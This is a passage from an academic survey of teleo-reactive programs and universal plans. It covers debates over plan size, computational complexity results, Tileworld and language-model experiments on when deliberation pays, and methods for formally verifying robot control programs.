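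A table also serves only one goal. An agent with 100 possible goals and a separate table for each needs 107 billion lines to cover its 30 features. If a goal can require each feature to be true, require it to be false or leave it open, there are $3^{30}$ possible goals, or about 206 trillion, and their tables would have about $2.2 \times 10^{23}$ lines in total.

Tables are wasteful, so Ginsberg made his argument about circuits of logic gates, which can share work between situations. Suppose there are $a$ actions, and the plan can switch each of them on or off in each situation. There are then $(2^a)^{2^n}$ possible plans. A circuit of $g$ two-input gates can take at most

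$$16^g (g+n)^{2g+a}$$

forms, because there are 16 types of gate, and each of the $2g + a$ inputs to the gates and actuators can come from any of $g + n$ signals. Each circuit computes only one plan, so there are far too few small circuits to go round. Ginsberg set the two numbers equal and concluded that a typical plan needs a number of gates on the order of $2^n$.

The exact solution is somewhat smaller, but it still grows exponentially. Merging similar actions does not help much, because even with a single action, where the circuit determines only whether to act, most plans need at least 20 million gates for 30 sensors and about $10^{16}$ for 60.

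This result is about the average plan, and Ginsberg accepted that a particular task might have a much smaller one. He thought Schoppers had to show that real tasks do. A small circuit is easy to build if one of the sensors reports "you should take action 1 now", but then the sensor has to do the difficult computation. Ginsberg made this complaint about Nilsson's plan for stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake", a problem with more than $9! = 362{,}880$ situations. The plan relied on sensors that reported how much of the word was complete and which block the robot had to move first to clear another.

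Ginsberg also used the example of the baby to argue against Schoppers. The robot puts down the first block and goes to fetch the second, and the baby moves the first. The robot goes back to fix it, and the baby moves it again. A person would soon try something new, such as carrying both blocks at once or locking the baby in the bathroom. The best choice could depend on where the baby is and whose baby it is. A T-R robot would follow its rules and keep returning for the block, but the baby would thwart its actions too often for Nilsson's guarantee to hold.

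His conclusion was narrower than the paper's hostile tone might suggest. He did not object to preparing reactions for all the reasonably likely situations, or even the vaguely likely ones. In the remaining situations, he argued, the agent must either replan or be permanently limited by its original design. He was content with a fixed, approximate plan for something like walking, but not for tasks in which the agent should be able to do better by thinking longer.

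### Two replies

*AI Magazine* printed two replies in the same issue, each disputing a different assumption. Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, rejected the idea that every situation needs its own entry. A cache is a store of answers that a program has already computed. Schoppers's plans cache reactions for whole classes of situations, which uses more memory but reduces the agent's average response time. With 30 features, a rule that tests only three of them covers $2^{27}$ situations, about 134 million, because the other 27 features can have any values.

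*Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989) distinguishes pure reactive plans, which specify an action in every situation, from caching plans, which do so only in some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. Ginsberg's objection is much weaker against caching plans. But an agent with a cache still needs some way to act in situations the cache doesn't cover, and Ginsberg had already suggested that handling these took most of the effort.

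Five years later, Schoppers (1994) objected in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* to Ginsberg's assumption that the features are independent. With nine blocks, for example, there are 72 features of the form "block *x* is on block *y*" and nine of the form "block *x* is on the table". If these 81 features were independent, there would be $2^{81}$ situations, or about $2.4 \times 10^{24}$. But each block rests on either the table or one of the other eight blocks, so there are at most $9^9$ arrangements, about 387 million.

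For $N$ blocks, the number of situations is roughly $N^N$. Schoppers reported that actual universal plans for this domain grow only as $N^3$, which is 729 for nine blocks. He attributed the slower growth to variables that the agent binds at run time, so that one rule can apply to any block. He also estimated more generally that plans with variables would be smaller by many orders of magnitude in other domains.

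Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, rejected the assumption that the properties of a typical function are evidence about a typical task. Ginsberg's count applies to every kind of computation, so the same reasoning would imply that vision is impossible, because an arbitrary function of a million pixels needs an astronomically large circuit. Vision is possible because images have structure, and Chapman saw every reason to expect that the relation between perception and action has structure too.

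Ginsberg himself noticed a version of this difficulty, since a computer running a planner is also a collection of gates. He defended planning partly on the grounds that the environment behaves predictably, but Chapman pointed out that a reactive system can exploit the same regularities. So the count shows that a reactive design needs some structure to exploit, which someone has to find in each task, but not that planning is better than reacting.

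Chapman added that Pengi, the game-playing system he had built with Agre, remembers things in its visual system. It can therefore act differently even when its sensor readings are the same, so it does not fit Ginsberg's definition of a universal plan.

### A small circuit for a large problem

To support his reply, Chapman built Blockhead, a program that solves a more general version of the fruitcake problem. It copies any stack of labelled blocks given to it as a model. He showed it working with 45 blocks, which have about $10^{56}$ configurations, although its central circuit has only 152 gates.

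The circuit controls a visual system with a handful of markers, which are pointers to places in the image. It can move a marker by a given distance, make it jump to the next object in some direction, or place it on a block with a particular label. It receives information only about the marked places. Blockhead makes its copy as follows:

1. It places a marker on the bottom block of the rightmost stack, which is the model.
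2. It places a second marker on another block with the same label.
3. It moves a third marker to the top of the pile that contains this second block. If anything is on top of the block, Blockhead puts the topmost piece of junk on the table and repeats the step.
4. It adds the free block to the copy and moves the first marker up the model by one block. If the marker is now over empty space, the copy is complete. Otherwise, Blockhead looks for the next block.

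Most of the $10^{56}$ configurations differ in ways that do not matter to this procedure. For example, if a block has junk on top of it, Blockhead removes the junk without having to identify the blocks in it. A person can also change the word by building a different model, without changing the circuit.

The figure of 152 gates leaves out Blockhead's visual system, which does much of the processing. The visual system was also partly a shortcut, because it read the positions of blocks directly from the simulator's data. Ginsberg's complaint about convenient sensors therefore applies somewhat here, but less than it did to Nilsson's plan, because Chapman's operations for moving markers would be useful in many visual tasks, while a sensor for how much of "fruitcake" is complete is useful in only one.

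Chapman called both the program and the problem trivial. He also acknowledged that even Pengi was specific to its domain, did not improve with practice and could not recognise certain kinds of new situation. He attributed these faults to the system rather than to the research programme behind it, and hoped that learning would remove them.

### What the proofs rule out

Blockhead does not look for the shortest way to build its stack, which would be a much harder problem. Gupta and Nau (1991) proved in *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning* that finding a shortest plan in the blocks world is NP-hard, even if the goal specifies the position of every block.

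A universal plan is unlikely to avoid this difficulty, even though its designer can do all the hard computation in advance. According to Jonsson and Bäckström's *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996), Bart Selman proved in 1994 that unless $\mathrm{NP} \subseteq \mathrm{P/poly}$, there is a blocks-world goal for which no universal plan of polynomial size and polynomial running time generates the shortest sequence of actions.

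"Polynomial" here means that the size and time grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. P/poly contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time if it also receives a polynomial amount of stored advice, which must be the same for all inputs of a given length. Preparing the advice can take any amount of time. A compact universal plan is advice of this kind. Its designer may take years to prepare it, but the robot must be able to store it and use it quickly.

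No one has proved that NP lies outside P/poly. Most complexity theorists believe it does, because otherwise the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes that seem to get increasingly difficult, would collapse to its second level.

Selman's result doesn't rule out small, fast plans that reach the goal with some unnecessary moves, as Blockhead does. It is also about how plans grow as the number of blocks increases, so it doesn't establish whether a plan for 20 particular blocks would fit in a robot's memory.

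Jonsson and Bäckström proved a stronger result for planning in general. In some domains, no small and fast universal plan can reach the goal from every situation where the goal is reachable, again unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Their construction is equivalent to a panel with $n$ switches and $8n^3$ lamps. The robot can set each switch up or down once, after which the switch locks. It can light a lamp only if one of the switches connected to that lamp is in the right position, and the goal is to light them all. Some lamps start on, and those that start off define a logical puzzle.

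A successful run takes at most $8n^3 + 2n$ steps. If a small, fast plan always succeeded on solvable panels, a computer could run it for that many steps to find out whether any puzzle had a solution. These puzzles are among the hardest problems in NP, so all of NP would lie in P/poly. The locking switches make the domain difficult because one wrong setting can make the goal unreachable. In the ordinary blocks world, a robot can always recover from a mistake by putting the blocks back on the table.

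The proof covers any mechanism that is both small and fast, including one that uses variables. Schoppers's $N^3$ plans show that the blocks world has exploitable structure, but they don't guarantee that other domains do.

Universal plans are easy to construct in principle if either memory or time is unlimited. With unlimited memory, the designer can store the whole function as a decision tree, and the robot needs to check at most 30 features to find the action for any of a billion situations. With unlimited time, the robot can run a planner before every step, take the first action of a shortest plan and discard the rest. This program is small and behaves exactly like a universal plan, but it deliberates at every step.

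The planner in this second construction has to find shortest plans. Suppose the robot's goal is to press a button, which it can do whether a door is open or closed. A planner that doesn't look for shortest plans might return "close the door, then press" when the door is open, and "open the door, then press" when it is closed. Either plan works if the robot carries it out in full, but a robot that replans after each step would open and close the door forever.

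Jonsson and Bäckström warned against reading their results too negatively. They thought universal plans could have great advantages where the world changes quickly. They also pointed out that an efficient universal plan exists whenever a computer can find shortest plans in polynomial time.

Randomness is another partial solution. In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000) gave plans a source of random numbers and relaxed the definition of completeness. They proved that, for a restricted class of problems, there are small randomised plans that choose each action quickly. This class is as hard overall as unrestricted planning, so running one of these plans may still take a very large number of actions. In their experiments, neither their randomised planner nor Graphplan, a deterministic planner, was consistently faster, and no single feature of a domain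 reliably predicted how well the randomised planner would do.

### What parameters can save

Nilsson addressed the size problem by binding parameters at run time. He called this a rudimentary form of planning and argued that it lets a T-R program be universal and still compact.

He is right about *goto(loc)*. Suppose a robot moves on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 positions and can face in 360 directions. A table for one destination needs 360 million lines, and tables for every destination need 360 trillion. *Goto* covers all these cases with three rules, because the same formula gives the right direction for every pair of positions.

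Suppose the user wants the robot to close a door. The robot has an arm that can push the door shut, but no one has written rules for doing so, so no value of *loc* will make the robot close it. If the user enters the door's location, the robot drives there, finds that its goal condition is true, and stops beside the open door.

Parameters can also fail within a single kind of task. *Amble* gets around obstacles only if its function for choosing intermediate points returns good ones. In a maze with many dead ends, that function would have to do most of the planning, which is the same complaint Ginsberg made about sensors. Binding parameters saves space when one rule or formula is right for all the values. Chess is much less regular in this way, since moving one piece by a single square can change the best move.

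Nilsson accepted Ginsberg's observation that in several domains an agent must leave most of its planning until run time. He suggested that a planner could extend a T-R program whenever none of the program's conditions held. Ginsberg had already discussed a similar proposal from Nilsson's earlier work, in which one of the actions was to plan. Ginsberg thought this made the reactive part a way to store plans the agent already had.

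### More than one goal

A plain T-R program has a single goal, the condition in its first rule. That condition can have several parts, such as "the letter is in room 1 and the parcel is in room 2". The programmer can write rules for delivering the letter, followed by rules for delivering the parcel, because taking the parcel to room 2 doesn't move the letter.

The approach fails when progress on one goal undoes the other. For example, if a program's first condition requires the robot to be at the charger and the bar at the same time, no action can achieve it, so the program cannot have the regression property.

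The programmer might instead put a complete set of charger rules above the bar rules. But if the charger rules are universal, one of them always applies, so the robot never reaches the bar rules. If she restricted the charger rules to situations in which the robot is away from the charger, the robot would drive to the charger, set off for the bar, detect that it was no longer at the charger and turn back. It could repeat this at the charger's edge indefinitely.

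A better version sends the robot to the charger when its battery falls below 20% and keeps it there until the battery reaches 90%. This works, but the robot now needs some memory, because at 50% it may need either to keep charging or to go to the bar. The programmer has also decided in advance how these two goals interact. With ten goals, there are 45 pairs to consider, and a change of priorities may require new rules. An agent with an explicit list of goals, like Fisher's, can reorder them while running.

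Combinations of goals also increase the number of lines needed. If any combination of ten goals can be active at once, there are 1,023 sets of active goals. With a separate table for each set, the 30-feature agent would need about 1.1 trillion lines, and someone would still have to decide what the agent should do when goals in a set conflict.

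## When is deliberation worth the time it takes?

An agent with no stored response to its situation has to work one out during the run. Bratman and colleagues pointed out that the longer this takes, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine the assumptions behind the agent's reasoning.

Deliberation can make an agent act too late only if the environment can change while the agent is deliberating. Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, call such an environment dynamic and any other static. Researchers usually train language-model agents to reason in static environments. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) considers this adequate for coding and most computer use, where nothing happens until the agent acts.

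Even a good answer can come too late. Schut and Wooldridge's survey gives the example of MYCIN, an early expert system that advised on infectious diseases. If a laboratory needed 48 hours to identify an infection, MYCIN could not reach a decision until then, but physicians often have to act sooner, on early signs of bacterial growth.

### A goal that may disappear

A small calculation shows when the delay is worthwhile. Suppose a goal is worth $V$ and disappears with probability $q$ at each time step. An agent that acts at once needs $n$ steps and succeeds with probability $s_0$ if the goal lasts that long. If it first plans for $d$ steps, it succeeds with the higher probability $s_1$, but the goal has to last longer. The expected values are

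$$V s_0 (1-q)^n \quad \text{and} \quad V s_1 (1-q)^{n+d},$$

so planning is better if

$$(1-q)^d > \frac{s_0}{s_1}.$$

In the table, the goal is worth 100 points, acting takes ten steps and planning takes four. Planning raises the probability of success from 0.6 to 0.9.

| Chance per step that the goal disappears | Expected points, acting at once | Expected points, planning first | Longest delay worth accepting |
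|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54.3 | 78.2 | 40 steps |
| 5% | 35.9 | 43.9 | 7 steps |
| 10% | 20.9 | 20.6 | 3 steps |
| 20% | 6.4 | 4.0 | 1 step |

The goal's value does not affect whether the agent should deliberate, because the delay puts the same fraction of that value at risk whether the goal is worth 100 points or 1,000. The value would matter if planning also used fuel, or time that the agent could spend on another goal.

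If planning only shortens the route and leaves the probability of success unchanged, $q$ drops out as well. The agent should then plan whenever planning takes fewer steps than it saves. For example, spending four steps on planning to save six steps of driving is worthwhile no matter how quickly goals disappear.

An agent that plans with an anytime algorithm can decide when to stop while it is planning, because the algorithm always has an answer available and the answer improves the longer it runs. Suppose the probability of success is 0.60 without planning and rises to 0.75, 0.84, 0.89 and 0.91 over four steps of planning. If $q$ is 5%, each extra step must raise the probability of success by more than 5.3% of its current value to make up for the added risk. The third step raises it by 6.0% and the fourth by 2.2%, so the agent should act after three steps.

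To do this calculation, however, the agent must estimate how much it would gain from more planning, which also takes time. The calculation treats the goal as either present or gone, but if the bar only moves, the goal remains and the robot may have to plan again.

### Tileworld

Researchers needed a test environment where they could control how fast the world changed. Pollack and Ringuette (1990) described one in *Introducing the Tileworld* and used it to evaluate a version of the reasoning strategy that Pollack had proposed with Bratman and Israel. An alternative was to work out every decision before the run, but they thought it an open question whether this would be feasible in complex domains.

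Tileworld is a grid containing an agent, tiles, holes and obstacles. The agent scores points by pushing tiles into holes. Holes appear and disappear at random, at rates the experimenter sets, so a hole may vanish while the agent is planning how to fill it or pushing a tile towards it.

Many later experiments used a simpler version without tiles, in which the agent scores by moving to a hole. It can see the whole grid without spending time on it and always makes a correct plan, but only for one hole at a time. These simplifications remove most sources of error, so differences in score come mainly from how the agent uses its time. They also make the planning very easy.

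Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used the simpler version to study how often an agent should reconsider its plans. They varied the commitment strategy to compare bold agents, which finish the current plan before making another, with cautious agents, which reconsider after every action. Simari and Parsons report in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent* that Kinny and Georgeff found performance depended on how often the agent reconsidered, how fast the world changed, how much information the agent had, and how likely its actions were to have their intended effects.

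### Bold and cautious agents

Schut and Wooldridge describe a later experiment of this kind in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*. They used a grid of 20 by 20 squares. A new hole appeared every 60 to 240 time steps, and each hole lasted between 240 and 960 steps. They ran 25 trials of 15,000 steps for each setting.

They varied dynamism and planning cost. Dynamism is the number of steps the world takes for each step the agent takes, and ranged from 1 to 80. Planning cost, $p$, is the number of time steps the agent needs to make a plan, and was 0, 1, 2 or 4. The main measure was effectiveness, the agent's score divided by the score it could in principle have achieved.

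When planning took no time, the bold agent did better than the cautious one while the world changed slowly, but the cautious agent overtook it at a dynamism of about 28. If the holes' lifetimes are in world steps, a hole at that dynamism lasts for roughly 9 to 34 of the agent's moves. The agent can move diagonally, so the longest trip across the grid takes 19 moves, and many holes could disappear during a long trip. If a bold agent's hole disappears three moves into a twelve-move trip, the agent wastes the other nine moves walking to an empty square.

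The bold agent's lead in slow worlds is harder to explain. Schut and Wooldridge appeal to the intuition that an agent should keep its plan if little is likely to change. But the usual reason for keeping a plan is that replanning takes time, and in this condition it took none. Something else in the simulation must have made the cautious agent do worse, and they do not identify it.

Once planning took time, the cautious agent's performance fell the most. It plans before every move, so if each plan takes four steps, a trip of ten moves takes 50 steps, compared with 14 for the bold agent.

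### Choosing when to reconsider

Schut and Wooldridge also tested an adaptive agent, which decides during the run whether to reconsider. They based it on a method by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald that treats deliberation as one more action the agent could take. The agent deliberates if the expected improvement is worth more than the time deliberating takes. Otherwise it performs its default action, which here is the next step of its plan.

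In Tileworld, they replaced this calculation with a simple rule. The agent carries on with its plan if

$$\text{distance to its hole} < \frac{\text{average distance to a square on the grid}}{\text{expected number of new holes since it last deliberated}}.$$

Suppose the average distance is 8 and the agent expects two new holes to have appeared. The threshold is then 4, so the agent keeps going if its hole is three moves away and reconsiders if it is six moves away. The more new holes it expects, the closer its own hole has to be for it to keep going.

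When planning took no time, the adaptive agent was more effective than both fixed strategies at every level of dynamism. Its advantage over the bold agent shrank as planning became slower, and at a planning cost of 4 the two were about equally effective. However, the adaptive agent made far fewer moves, which would matter to a robot running on a battery.

Schut and Wooldridge measured commitment on a scale from 0 for a cautious agent to 1 for a bold one. If the agent carries out $k$ actions of an $n$-step plan before replanning, its commitment is $(k-1)/(n-1)$. The adaptive agent's commitment fell as the world changed faster, as expected. More surprisingly, it also fell as planning became slower, even though slow planning seems a good reason to replan less often.

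They explain that more can happen while the agent is making a long plan. That is true, but the Tileworld rule also omits the penalty for deliberation time that their general model subtracts. A slow planner expects more new holes after each round of planning, so the rule tells it to plan again sooner without counting the extra time this takes. This may be why the adaptive agent was no longer more effective when planning was slow.

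The agent also needs figures for how often holes appear. Schut and Wooldridge supplied these and assumed they stayed constant during the run, which they acknowledge is demanding. An agent that had to learn the rate of change might do worse, especially if the rate varied.

An agent that can detect changes directly may not need to estimate them. A Tileworld agent has reason to replan only when its target hole disappears or a closer one appears, so it could follow its plan like a bold agent until then. If planning takes four steps, an undisturbed trip of ten moves would still take 14 steps. If the hole disappeared after three moves, the agent would start a new plan at once instead of walking the remaining seven. Reconsidering at fixed intervals is worse in both cases, because the agent sometimes replans when nothing relevant has changed and sometimes too late.

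This reasoning assumes that the agent can detect events easily, as it can in the simplified Tileworld. On a robot, checking whether a distant bar is still there may require pointing a camera at it. Someone also has to decide which events matter. Schut and Wooldridge describe a method by Manuela Veloso and colleagues in which the agent monitors the features of the world that its plan depends on, and replans if one of them changes. They note that choosing these features depends heavily on the domain. Such a monitor is itself a condition-action rule whose action is to replan.

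More general rules have been hard to find. Working out which deliberation is most valuable in Russell and Wefald's model usually takes a great deal of computation. The Tileworld rule depends on distances to holes, so it would be useless to an agent scheduling aircraft. The philosopher Cariani (2024) argues in *Intention reconsideration in artificial agents* that all existing principles detailed enough to apply are either too specific to one task or too demanding to compute. Van Zee and Icard have also used Tileworld to develop several strategies for deciding when to reconsider.

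### Planners and ready-made policies

Bold, cautious and adaptive agents all deliberate about which hole to visit and plan how to reach it. Comparing them measures the value of reconsidering at the right time, but gives no direct evidence about whether an agent should represent its goals explicitly.

The simplified Tileworld does allow an indirect comparison. A T-R program could repeatedly compute the position of the nearest hole and pass it to *goto*. A cautious agent also selects the nearest hole before every move. With no obstacles, the robot would therefore make the same moves as a cautious agent whose planning took no time, except when choosing between equally close holes. This makes the cautious agent's results at a planning cost of 0 a reasonable estimate of the T-R program's performance. By that estimate, the T-R program would beat a bold agent in fast-changing worlds even if the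 bold agent's planning also took no time.

The task is unusually favourable to the T-R program. In the original Tileworld, an agent that pushes a tile against a wall may be unable to get it back, so looking ahead is more valuable there. Nilsson's *goto* would also need many more rules to handle tiles and obstacles.

Simari and Parsons directly compared a BDI agent with a table of ready-made responses. They modelled Tileworld as a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states and actions, the probability of each result and the reward for each action. A computer can use this model to calculate a policy, a table of the best action for each state. They call an agent that follows such a policy a simple reflex agent, because all its deliberation is complete before the run. The policy is a universal plan optimised for expected reward.

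An $n \times n$ grid has $n^2$ possible positions for the agent, and each square may or may not contain a hole, so the number of states is

$$n^2 \, 2^{n^2}.$$

A 4 × 4 grid has about a million states, a 7 × 7 grid about $10^{16}$ and a 20 × 20 grid about $10^{123}$. Simari and Parsons could calculate an exact policy only for the 4 × 4 grid, so they used two kinds of approximation for the larger ones. In one, the agent considered only the nearest one, two or three holes. In the other, it combined the policies for four overlapping 4 × 4 grids around its current position.

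On the 7 × 7 grid, the best approximate policy, which used the three nearest holes, beat the BDI agent even when the agent's planning took no time. The BDI agent always planned for a single hole, while the policy could choose a hole partly because others were nearby. The policy's advantage therefore came from better preparation as well as from saving time during the run.

The result reversed on the 20 × 20 grid. The BDI agent, now with a planning cost of 2, did far better when the world changed slowly and was never worse. The difference was small at the highest rates of change, where holes often disappeared before either agent could reach them.

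The comparison on the large grid is not entirely even, because the BDI agent could see every square, while the policy made from 4 × 4 grids could use information only from squares within three cells of the agent. Simari and Parsons set this limit because a larger exact table was infeasible, but a *goto* program would not have it. Their results are good evidence about the computing resources that tables require, but weaker evidence that an agent in a large world has to deliberate. They also describe the work as preliminary, with 20 runs at each rate of change.

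### Language models under time pressure

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent comparison, in which language models play three games in real time. In Freeway, the agent crosses a road through moving traffic. In Snake, it eats apples that soon disappear, while avoiding obstacles and its own growing body. In Overcooked, it prepares meals with a partner that acts independently.

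Wen and colleagues measured time in tokens, the small units of text that a language model produces, so that the results would not depend on computer speed. The game advanced after a fixed number of tokens. If the model had not chosen a move by then, the game used a default move, which was to continue in the same direction in Freeway and Snake and to stay idle in Overcooked.

The reactive agent used DeepSeek V3, which answered briefly enough to choose a move at every step. The planning agent used DeepSeek R1, which reasoned for longer, often over several game steps, and then produced a series of moves. Wen and colleagues ran each agent 32 times per setting, scaled the scores to a range of 0 to 1 and averaged them over the three games.

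At medium difficulty, cutting the time per step from 32,000 tokens to 4,000 lowered the planning agent's score from 0.92 to 0.05, while the reactive agent's score stayed about the same. Making the games harder, with the time fixed at 8,000 tokens per step, lowered the reactive agent's score from 0.89 to 0.15.

One game of Snake shows both problems. The reactive agent went for the nearest apple, trapped itself, and crashed three steps later. The planning agent worked out that the apple was a trap, but the snake kept moving while it planned. The finished plan was based on an old position and steered the snake into a wall.

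Even the tightest limit allows more time than a robot usually has. A model that produces 50 tokens per second takes 80 seconds to write 4,000. When planning stops being worthwhile therefore depends on the model's speed as well as the game, because a faster model could do more reasoning in the same time. Wen and colleagues saw a similar pattern with proprietary models.

The two agents also use different models, so time is not the only difference between them. Simply interrupting a planner does not make it a good reactive controller. When Wen and colleagues cut off R1's reasoning so that it could respond at every step, it scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for the reactive agent using V3. It made useful moves mostly when its reasoning happened to finish within the limit.

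The reactive agent is also not a control loop like Nilsson's, since a language model still interprets the game and may reason briefly before each move. The experiment therefore tests how much reasoning helps under time pressure, and provides little evidence about whether an agent needs an explicit goal.

Another version of the planning agent was more like a T-R program. R1 wrote code that chose moves from the current observations, so it did its reasoning before the code ran. This helped in Freeway, which has a simple algorithmic solution. In Snake and Overcooked, the code did worse than moves R1 planned directly, because good play depended on search or on predicting the partner's likely actions, which R1 could not easily write as rules.

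## How is a teleo-reactive program verified?

A T-R program is written before the robot starts, so its programmer can check it in advance. A proof covers every situation that its assumptions allow, not just those that come up in tests. The proof can establish a safety property, such as the robot never driving off a table, or a progress property, such as the robot eventually holding the bar.

Nilsson suggested a verifier that would check the regression property against a model of the robot's actions. This would catch some programming mistakes, but such a model leaves out everything else that can happen. Clark and colleagues describe a robot that has to get close to a bottle. If someone moves the bottle away each time the robot is about to reach it, the robot chases it until its battery runs out. A proof of progress therefore also needs assumptions about the environment.

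For a long time, few researchers worked on such proofs. Morales Illán (2016), in *Desarrollo automatizado de sistemas Teleo-Reactivos a partir de objetivos*, reprints a systematic review of 53 studies that used or extended T-R programs between 1994 and 2011. Twenty-three of them applied the design to artificial intelligence, especially machine learning, and only ten dealt with its definition and formal basis. In one of the ten, Dongol and colleagues presented a logic for proving progress, which they developed further in their 2014 paper.

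### Proofs about intervals of time

Many logics describe a program's run as a sequence of separate states. A T-R robot's durative actions change its position continuously, so Dongol and colleagues use a logic of time intervals instead. With it, they can state that the robot sees a can throughout an interval, at some moment in it, or immediately after it. They can also split an interval in two and make a different statement about each part.

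They write their claims in the form

$$\{r\}\; P\; \{q\},$$

where $P$ is the program, $r$ is the rely condition and $q$ is the guarantee. The claim is that in every interval, if the environment satisfies $r$ and the robot runs $P$, then $q$ is true. The rely condition may not mention anything that the program controls. Otherwise, a programmer could prove that the robot drives to the depot by assuming that it does.

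One example is a can-carrying robot that can rotate, drive forward, and open or close its gripper. The proof shows that if a can is on the table at the start of an interval of length $L$ or more, then during the interval or immediately after it, a can is in the depot and the robot is no longer gripping it.

To prove this, they use a theorem that splits a list of rules into the top rule and the rest. The list reaches its goal within $L_1 + L_2$ if three things are true:

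- The rest of the list achieves either the top rule's condition or the goal within $L_1$.
- The top rule's action achieves the goal within $L_2$, as long as its condition stays true.
- The action does not make its own condition false before the goal is reached.

The same theorem then applies to the rest of the list, and to any program that a rule calls, until only single actions remain. A short program in the language Prolog does this splitting automatically. For the can robot, it produces seven claims about progress, one for each step of the job:

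| Step | Action | What the action has to achieve | Enough time for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rotate | The robot sees a can | One full turn |
| B | Open the gripper | The gripper is fully open | One full opening |
| C | Drive forward | The can is within the gripper's reach | The longest drive across the table |
| D | Close the gripper | The robot is holding the can | One full closing |
| E | Rotate | The robot sees the depot | One full turn |
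| F | Drive forward | The can is in the depot | The longest drive to the depot |
| G | Open the gripper | The robot has let go of the can | One full opening |

Prolog also produces six claims that an action keeps its own condition true. For example, driving towards a can must not make the robot lose sight of it.

### One step of the proof

Prolog only lists these claims, and people have to prove them. The proof of step A, with a robot that rotates at speed $\kappa$, is as follows:

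1. Suppose that there is a can on the table, and that the robot sees no can and rotates for at least $2\pi/\kappa$, the time one full turn takes.
2. The robot then points in every direction at least once.
3. If one of the cans stays where it is, the robot points at that can at some moment.
4. The sensor is accurate and has no delay, so the robot sees the can at that moment.

The third step needs a can that stays still, so the rely condition must include this assumption. Dongol and colleagues first assume that some can on the table is always still, but there may be no cans on the table. They then assume this only if there is a can, but the robot could then never carry off the last one. In the final version, a can has to stay still only while the robot sees no cans.

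The other steps add more assumptions, and the complete rely condition has five parts:

- The sensors are accurate and have no delay.
- If there are cans on the table and the robot sees none of them, at least one stays still.
- A can that the robot sees but is not holding stays still.
- The depot does not move.
- A can in the gripper stays there, and a can at the depot stays there while the robot lets go of it.

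An engineer can check this list of assumptions against the place where the robot will work. If people sometimes take cans off the table, for instance, the third assumption is false, and the engineer knows which part of the proof no longer applies.

The time limit $L$ is the sum of the seven times. Suppose a full turn takes 12.6 seconds, the longest drive takes 20 seconds, and opening or closing the gripper takes 2 seconds. $L$ is then two turns, two drives and three gripper movements, or about 71 seconds. Nilsson's argument limited only the number of rule changes, so adding a time limit makes the program more predictable.

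One of these times in the paper appears to be wrong. For step B, the paper divides the gripper's current gap by its speed, which gives the time the gripper would take to close. A gripper that starts almost shut needs longer than that to open. A larger value for B fixes the proof, but the Prolog program would not catch such an error because it does not check the parts that people fill in.

The rely condition excludes most of the disturbances that T-R programs are supposed to handle, such as someone moving the can during the approach. However, the claim is true of any sufficiently long interval, not just one that begins when the robot is switched on. The can robot keeps no record of earlier events, so the proof applies again once a disturbance is over. In the example, if there is still a can on the table, the robot finishes within 71 seconds of the last disturbance. If disturbances come more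 often than that, the proof does not guarantee success, though the robot may still succeed by luck. This makes precise Nilsson's condition that the environment should not interfere "too often".

### Programs that run side by side

A robot may also run several T-R programs at once, for example one for its wheels and another for its arm. *Reasoning About Teleo-Reactive Programs Under Parallel Composition* (Dongol and Hayes, 2011) gives a rule for combining proofs about such programs. Suppose the wheel program guarantees that the robot stands still whenever it is beside the table. The proof of the arm program's guarantee can then assume this. If both proofs succeed, both guarantees hold when the programs run together, and there is no need to analyse every combination of wheel and arm movements.

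The rule requires that the two programs never control the same quantity. Dongol and Hayes give the example of a hose that fills a tank while a pump empties it. If both programs set the rate at which the water level changes, their instructions conflict. To avoid this, one program sets the inflow and the other the outflow, and the change in level is calculated from the two. Dongol and Hayes apply the method to a controller for an industrial press.

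### Separating beliefs from the world

In the can robot's proof, the conditions of the rules are facts about the world, because the sensors are perfect. Clark and colleagues separate the two. They describe a run as a sequence of belief stores, where each belief store contains what the robot currently believes, and they use linear temporal logic, which has operators for "always", "eventually" and "next". Without its variables, their formula for how a T-R procedure $C$ works is

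$$\mathbf{G}\big[(\mathrm{do}\,C \land \mathrm{bel}\,K_i \land \neg\,\mathrm{bel}\,K_1 \land \dots \land \neg\,\mathrm{bel}\,K_{i-1}) \Rightarrow \mathrm{do}\,a_i\big].$$

The formula means that at every moment, if the robot is running procedure $C$, believes condition $i$ and does not believe any earlier condition, then it is performing action $i$. It describes only the program, so a robot that stops because it wrongly believes it is close to a bottle still follows the formula.

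Three kinds of assumption connect the program to the world. Action assumptions link commands to movements. For example, "turn at speed 0.5" makes the robot rotate at that speed, or within 10% of it if the wheels slip. Physical assumptions describe the effects of these movements. Sensor assumptions link the state of the world to the robot's beliefs.

Clark and colleagues use these to prove that the last rule of their bottle program has the regression property. The rule makes the robot turn on the spot while it sees no bottle. Suppose no bottle ever comes in front of the robot. It then never believes it sees one, so it keeps sending the command to turn, and its body keeps rotating. But according to their physical assumption, a robot that keeps rotating until a bottle is in front of it will eventually have one there. This contradicts the supposition, so a bottle must come into view, and a higher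 rule takes over.

The proof depends mostly on the physical assumption, which is close to the conclusion itself. Under this assumption, a bottle must eventually appear in front of the robot, so the table can't stay empty. The 2014 proof starts from simpler facts about where the cans are and derives how long a turn takes, whereas "eventually" in linear temporal logic sets no deadline. With the newer approach, however, an engineer can change one kind of assumption separately. For example, a camera specialist could supply a more realistic sensor assumption without changing the description of the program.

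### Checking every state automatically

A person has to construct each of these proofs. In model checking, a computer instead explores every state that a model can reach and checks whether any of them breaks a stated property. Sato's *Automatic Verification of Teleo-reactive Programs Using a Model Checker* presents a compiler that translates programs in TeleoR, the later language based on T-R programs, into input for the model checker MCMAS. The compiler handles only a restricted class of programs. The full language can express any computation, so no automatic method could decide every question about every program in it.

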